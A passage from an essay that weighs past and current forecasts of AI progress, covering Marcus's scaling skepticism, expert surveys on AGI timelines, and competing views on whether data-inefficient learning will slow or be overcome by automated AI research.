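| Deep learning needs to be combined with symbolic methods | Marcus, 2022 | Undecided |
| Models won't grow a thousandfold again | LessWrong post, 2022 | Right |
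| Performance gains won't speed up | LessWrong post, 2022 | Probably wrong |
| Gains from scaling up pretraining are shrinking | Reports of 2024 | Probably right |
| Progress will continue, but more slowly | Obsolete, 2024 | Probably wrong |

Marcus based the first claim on research by DeepMind and others, which found that models larger than GPT-3 improved little on some measures, including reasoning, common sense and truthfulness. He concluded that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". But models' reasoning then improved greatly, and by September 2026 the best model could solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

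In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. That claim is much harder to refute, because it could be true even if models improved quickly for decades, and because much of the recent improvement came from training models to reason at length, not just from making them bigger. But the essay also said that returns might already be diminishing, which can be checked.

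Marcus's forecast about trustworthiness held up better. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who stirs a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying. Today's models handle such stories far better, but models were still making false statements long after 2022. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) called factuality arguably the biggest area of AI research and reported that most scientists were pessimistic about solving it soon.

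The point about radiologists was a reply to Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators. In 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Even in the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram. Following Hinton's advice would have worsened the shortage of radiologists in Germany's screening program.

It is hard to say what evidence would settle the claim about symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to symbols, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. Marcus's best evidence was a 2021 contest in NetHack, which generates a new dungeon for each game, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by a score of three to one. But he also counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a hybrid because it combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. By that standard,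 a language model that writes and runs a program might be a hybrid too, and its success would support both sides.

The LessWrong author argued that the impressive results of the previous three years had come from running very large models on new problems, using methods from 2018 or earlier. The author added that the largest training runs already cost about $10 million and nobody was yet willing to spend billions, so another thousandfold increase in size was out of reach.

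The prediction about size has held. By Dwarkesh Patel's estimate, the largest models of 2026 are only about 70 times the size of Chinchilla, which the author named as the leading language model of its kind. Performance nevertheless improved faster, at least on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Companies increased training computation about fivefold a year, or roughly 600-fold over four years, and used much of it for purposes other than making models larger.

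The author was also right that the progress came from few ideas. The transformer alone accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. But a commenter pointed out that if the field could get so far on so few new ideas, one more might bring several more years of improvement. Training models to reason at length seems to have been such an idea.

The 2024 reports were about pretraining. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Obsolete noted that Sutskever's new company had far less money than its competitors, which gave him a reason to make this claim. According to The Information, OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at coding. Researchers blamed a shortage of good text.

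Obsolete distinguished a plateau in pretraining from one in deep learning as a whole, because OpenAI had just shown with o1 that a model could do better by reasoning for longer. It still expected slower progress than in the years since AlexNet, and doubted that the new approach would be affordable, since each equal gain in o1's score took several times as much computation as the one before.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) agrees that limited data has reduced the gains from scaling up pretraining, but says the overall pace of progress held up in 2025 because of new techniques such as reinforcement learning. The Epoch index rose faster after o1 than before, although it can't be used to compare either period with the 2010s.

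In both 2022 and 2024, people found a real limit on one source of progress and underestimated what other sources could add. Thompson and colleagues did much the same in 2020 with the cost of computing. These cases give some reason to distrust the next announcement of a limit, but not a strong one, because they are only a handful of famous examples. A fair record would also score the optimists' forecasts, including Hinton's on radiology.

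### What experts expect

Supporters of the slowdown claim often cite AAAI's survey. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported the survey's best-known result: 76% of those who answered the question thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% does not describe all 475. Just over 55% chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other AI with a physical body). In its chapter on embodied AI, AAAI warns of bias from this self-selection.

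The question's wording matters more than the sample of respondents. A researcher who expects very fast progress could still answer "unlikely" because they think AGI needs one more invention. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach in early 2025, when companies had just begun to train models to reason at length. If that training leads to AGI, some respondents who answered "unlikely" could say they were wrong, while others could say the training was the missing invention.

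Marcus has support among these researchers. Of those who answered, 61.8% said symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

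People who quote the year 2050 often leave out that assumption. An expert who gave the median answer to both questions would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (half of 80%), and would name a later year for a 50% chance.

However, these experts may be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is more informative than another opinion because it compares forecasts with results, but it concerns benchmarks. An expert can greatly underestimate how well AI will score on a mathematics test and still be right about when it will outperform nearly all lawyers, managers and teachers.

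Some of the panel's answers are also hard to interpret. One question described several scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each one when the time came. The institute reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. But a forecaster who thinks 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario answers "30%" whether they are 99% sure of that share or only 51% sure.

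*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) cautions that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting, so their predictions are not a reliable guide. Surveys can show that doubt about current methods is common among people who know them well and that there is no consensus on dates, but they cannot measure how fast the field is moving, and AAAI's question about scaling did not ask about speed.

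### Four forecasts from the same weakness

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that today's models need far more data than people do to learn a new skill. Yarrow Bouchard, Patel, Steven Byrnes and Forethought all start from that weakness but make very different forecasts.

In a post from late 2025, Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. She thinks that having a skill means being able to adapt when circumstances change. Some leading StarCraft II players suspect that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off in the top league because the few people at that level played it repeatedly and learned to beat it. AlphaStar could not learn from those games.

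She also argues that more data and computation can't make up for slow learning. Many skills leave few records; psychotherapy sessions, for example, are private. She also cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again would take about five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

Even if all this is right, her forecast needs a further premise, that nobody will find a much more efficient way to learn by 2032. Bouchard says that the discovery could come soon or take much longer than 100 years. That uncertainty doesn't support odds of 1 in 1,000. Suppose the chance of a discovery is the same every year, and that it takes 100 years to reach even odds. The chance within seven years is then

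1 − 2^(−7/100) = 4.7%

If turning the discovery into AGI took five of those seven years, the chance would still be 1.4%. The seven-year figure would drop to 0.1% only if it took nearly 5,000 years to reach even odds.

Patel thinks AI can automate a lot of work without learning efficiently. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he compares a model to a person who has to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who could work on only one project at a time, but a trained model can apply what it learned to billions of sessions. A skill that costs $10 million to teach a model adds $10 to each use if customers use it a million times, but $10,000 if they use it a thousand times.

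The argument therefore depends on how much work consists of common tasks that a company can train for in advance. The best objection is that many jobs mix common tasks with unusual ones, and a worker who can't handle the unusual ones still needs someone else to do them. Patel largely accepts this. He says software engineering is full of unfamiliar problems, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

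If Byrnes is right that the brain's learning method is still undiscovered and would need only a gaming graphics card to run, trends in spending and language-model scores are of little use for predicting when AGI will arrive. It could be decades away, or it could follow quickly from one discovery in a small laboratory.

Byrnes's forecast depends on the missing method needing little computation. The transformer gives reason to doubt that it will, because it saved far more computation in large models than in small ones. A better learning method might likewise show its value only on large computers, and the companies that own them would then probably find it first. Byrnes could point to the brain as an example of efficient learning, but nobody knows how much computation it would take to imitate one.

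Forethought expects AI to remove the weakness itself, in four steps:

1. Companies use today's data-hungry methods to train AI systems until they are as good at AI research as the companies' human researchers. The companies do this work themselves, so they can study every failure and write new training tasks.
2. The automated researchers speed up progress in software, which makes the next generation of automated researchers better still.
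3. They find a learning method that needs as little data as people do, or less.
4. Companies apply the new method to other jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would supply about 300 years of experience.

Forethought argues that a learning method developed in a data centre could still work in the messier outside world, because learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Forethought also allows for two delays, because automated researchers would have no textbooks or tutorials about techniques they had just invented, and data better than the best human work is harder to produce. It would be surprised if these delays more than doubled the time needed for the second and third steps. It then expects AI to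 learn most work in competitive industries within about a year, although it admits that firms may refuse to share data that gives them an advantage.

The later steps depend on the first, in which the systems have to do the research while they still learn slowly. Bouchard considers this impossible because research changes constantly and a researcher has to adapt to new results from little data. Forethought is less sure of this step than of the later ones. It says limited data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, partly because there is little data showing good judgement about what to study.

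Computing power may be a bigger obstacle than data. During the second step, software would improve much faster than companies could build data centres, so the automated researchers would have to work with roughly the same computers throughout. If new methods help mainly as computing power grows, as the transformer did, progress would be slower than past trends suggest. Forethought accepts that this could "very plausibly" block the acceleration, but leaves the problem out of its conclusion because it classes it as a shortage of computing power, not of data.
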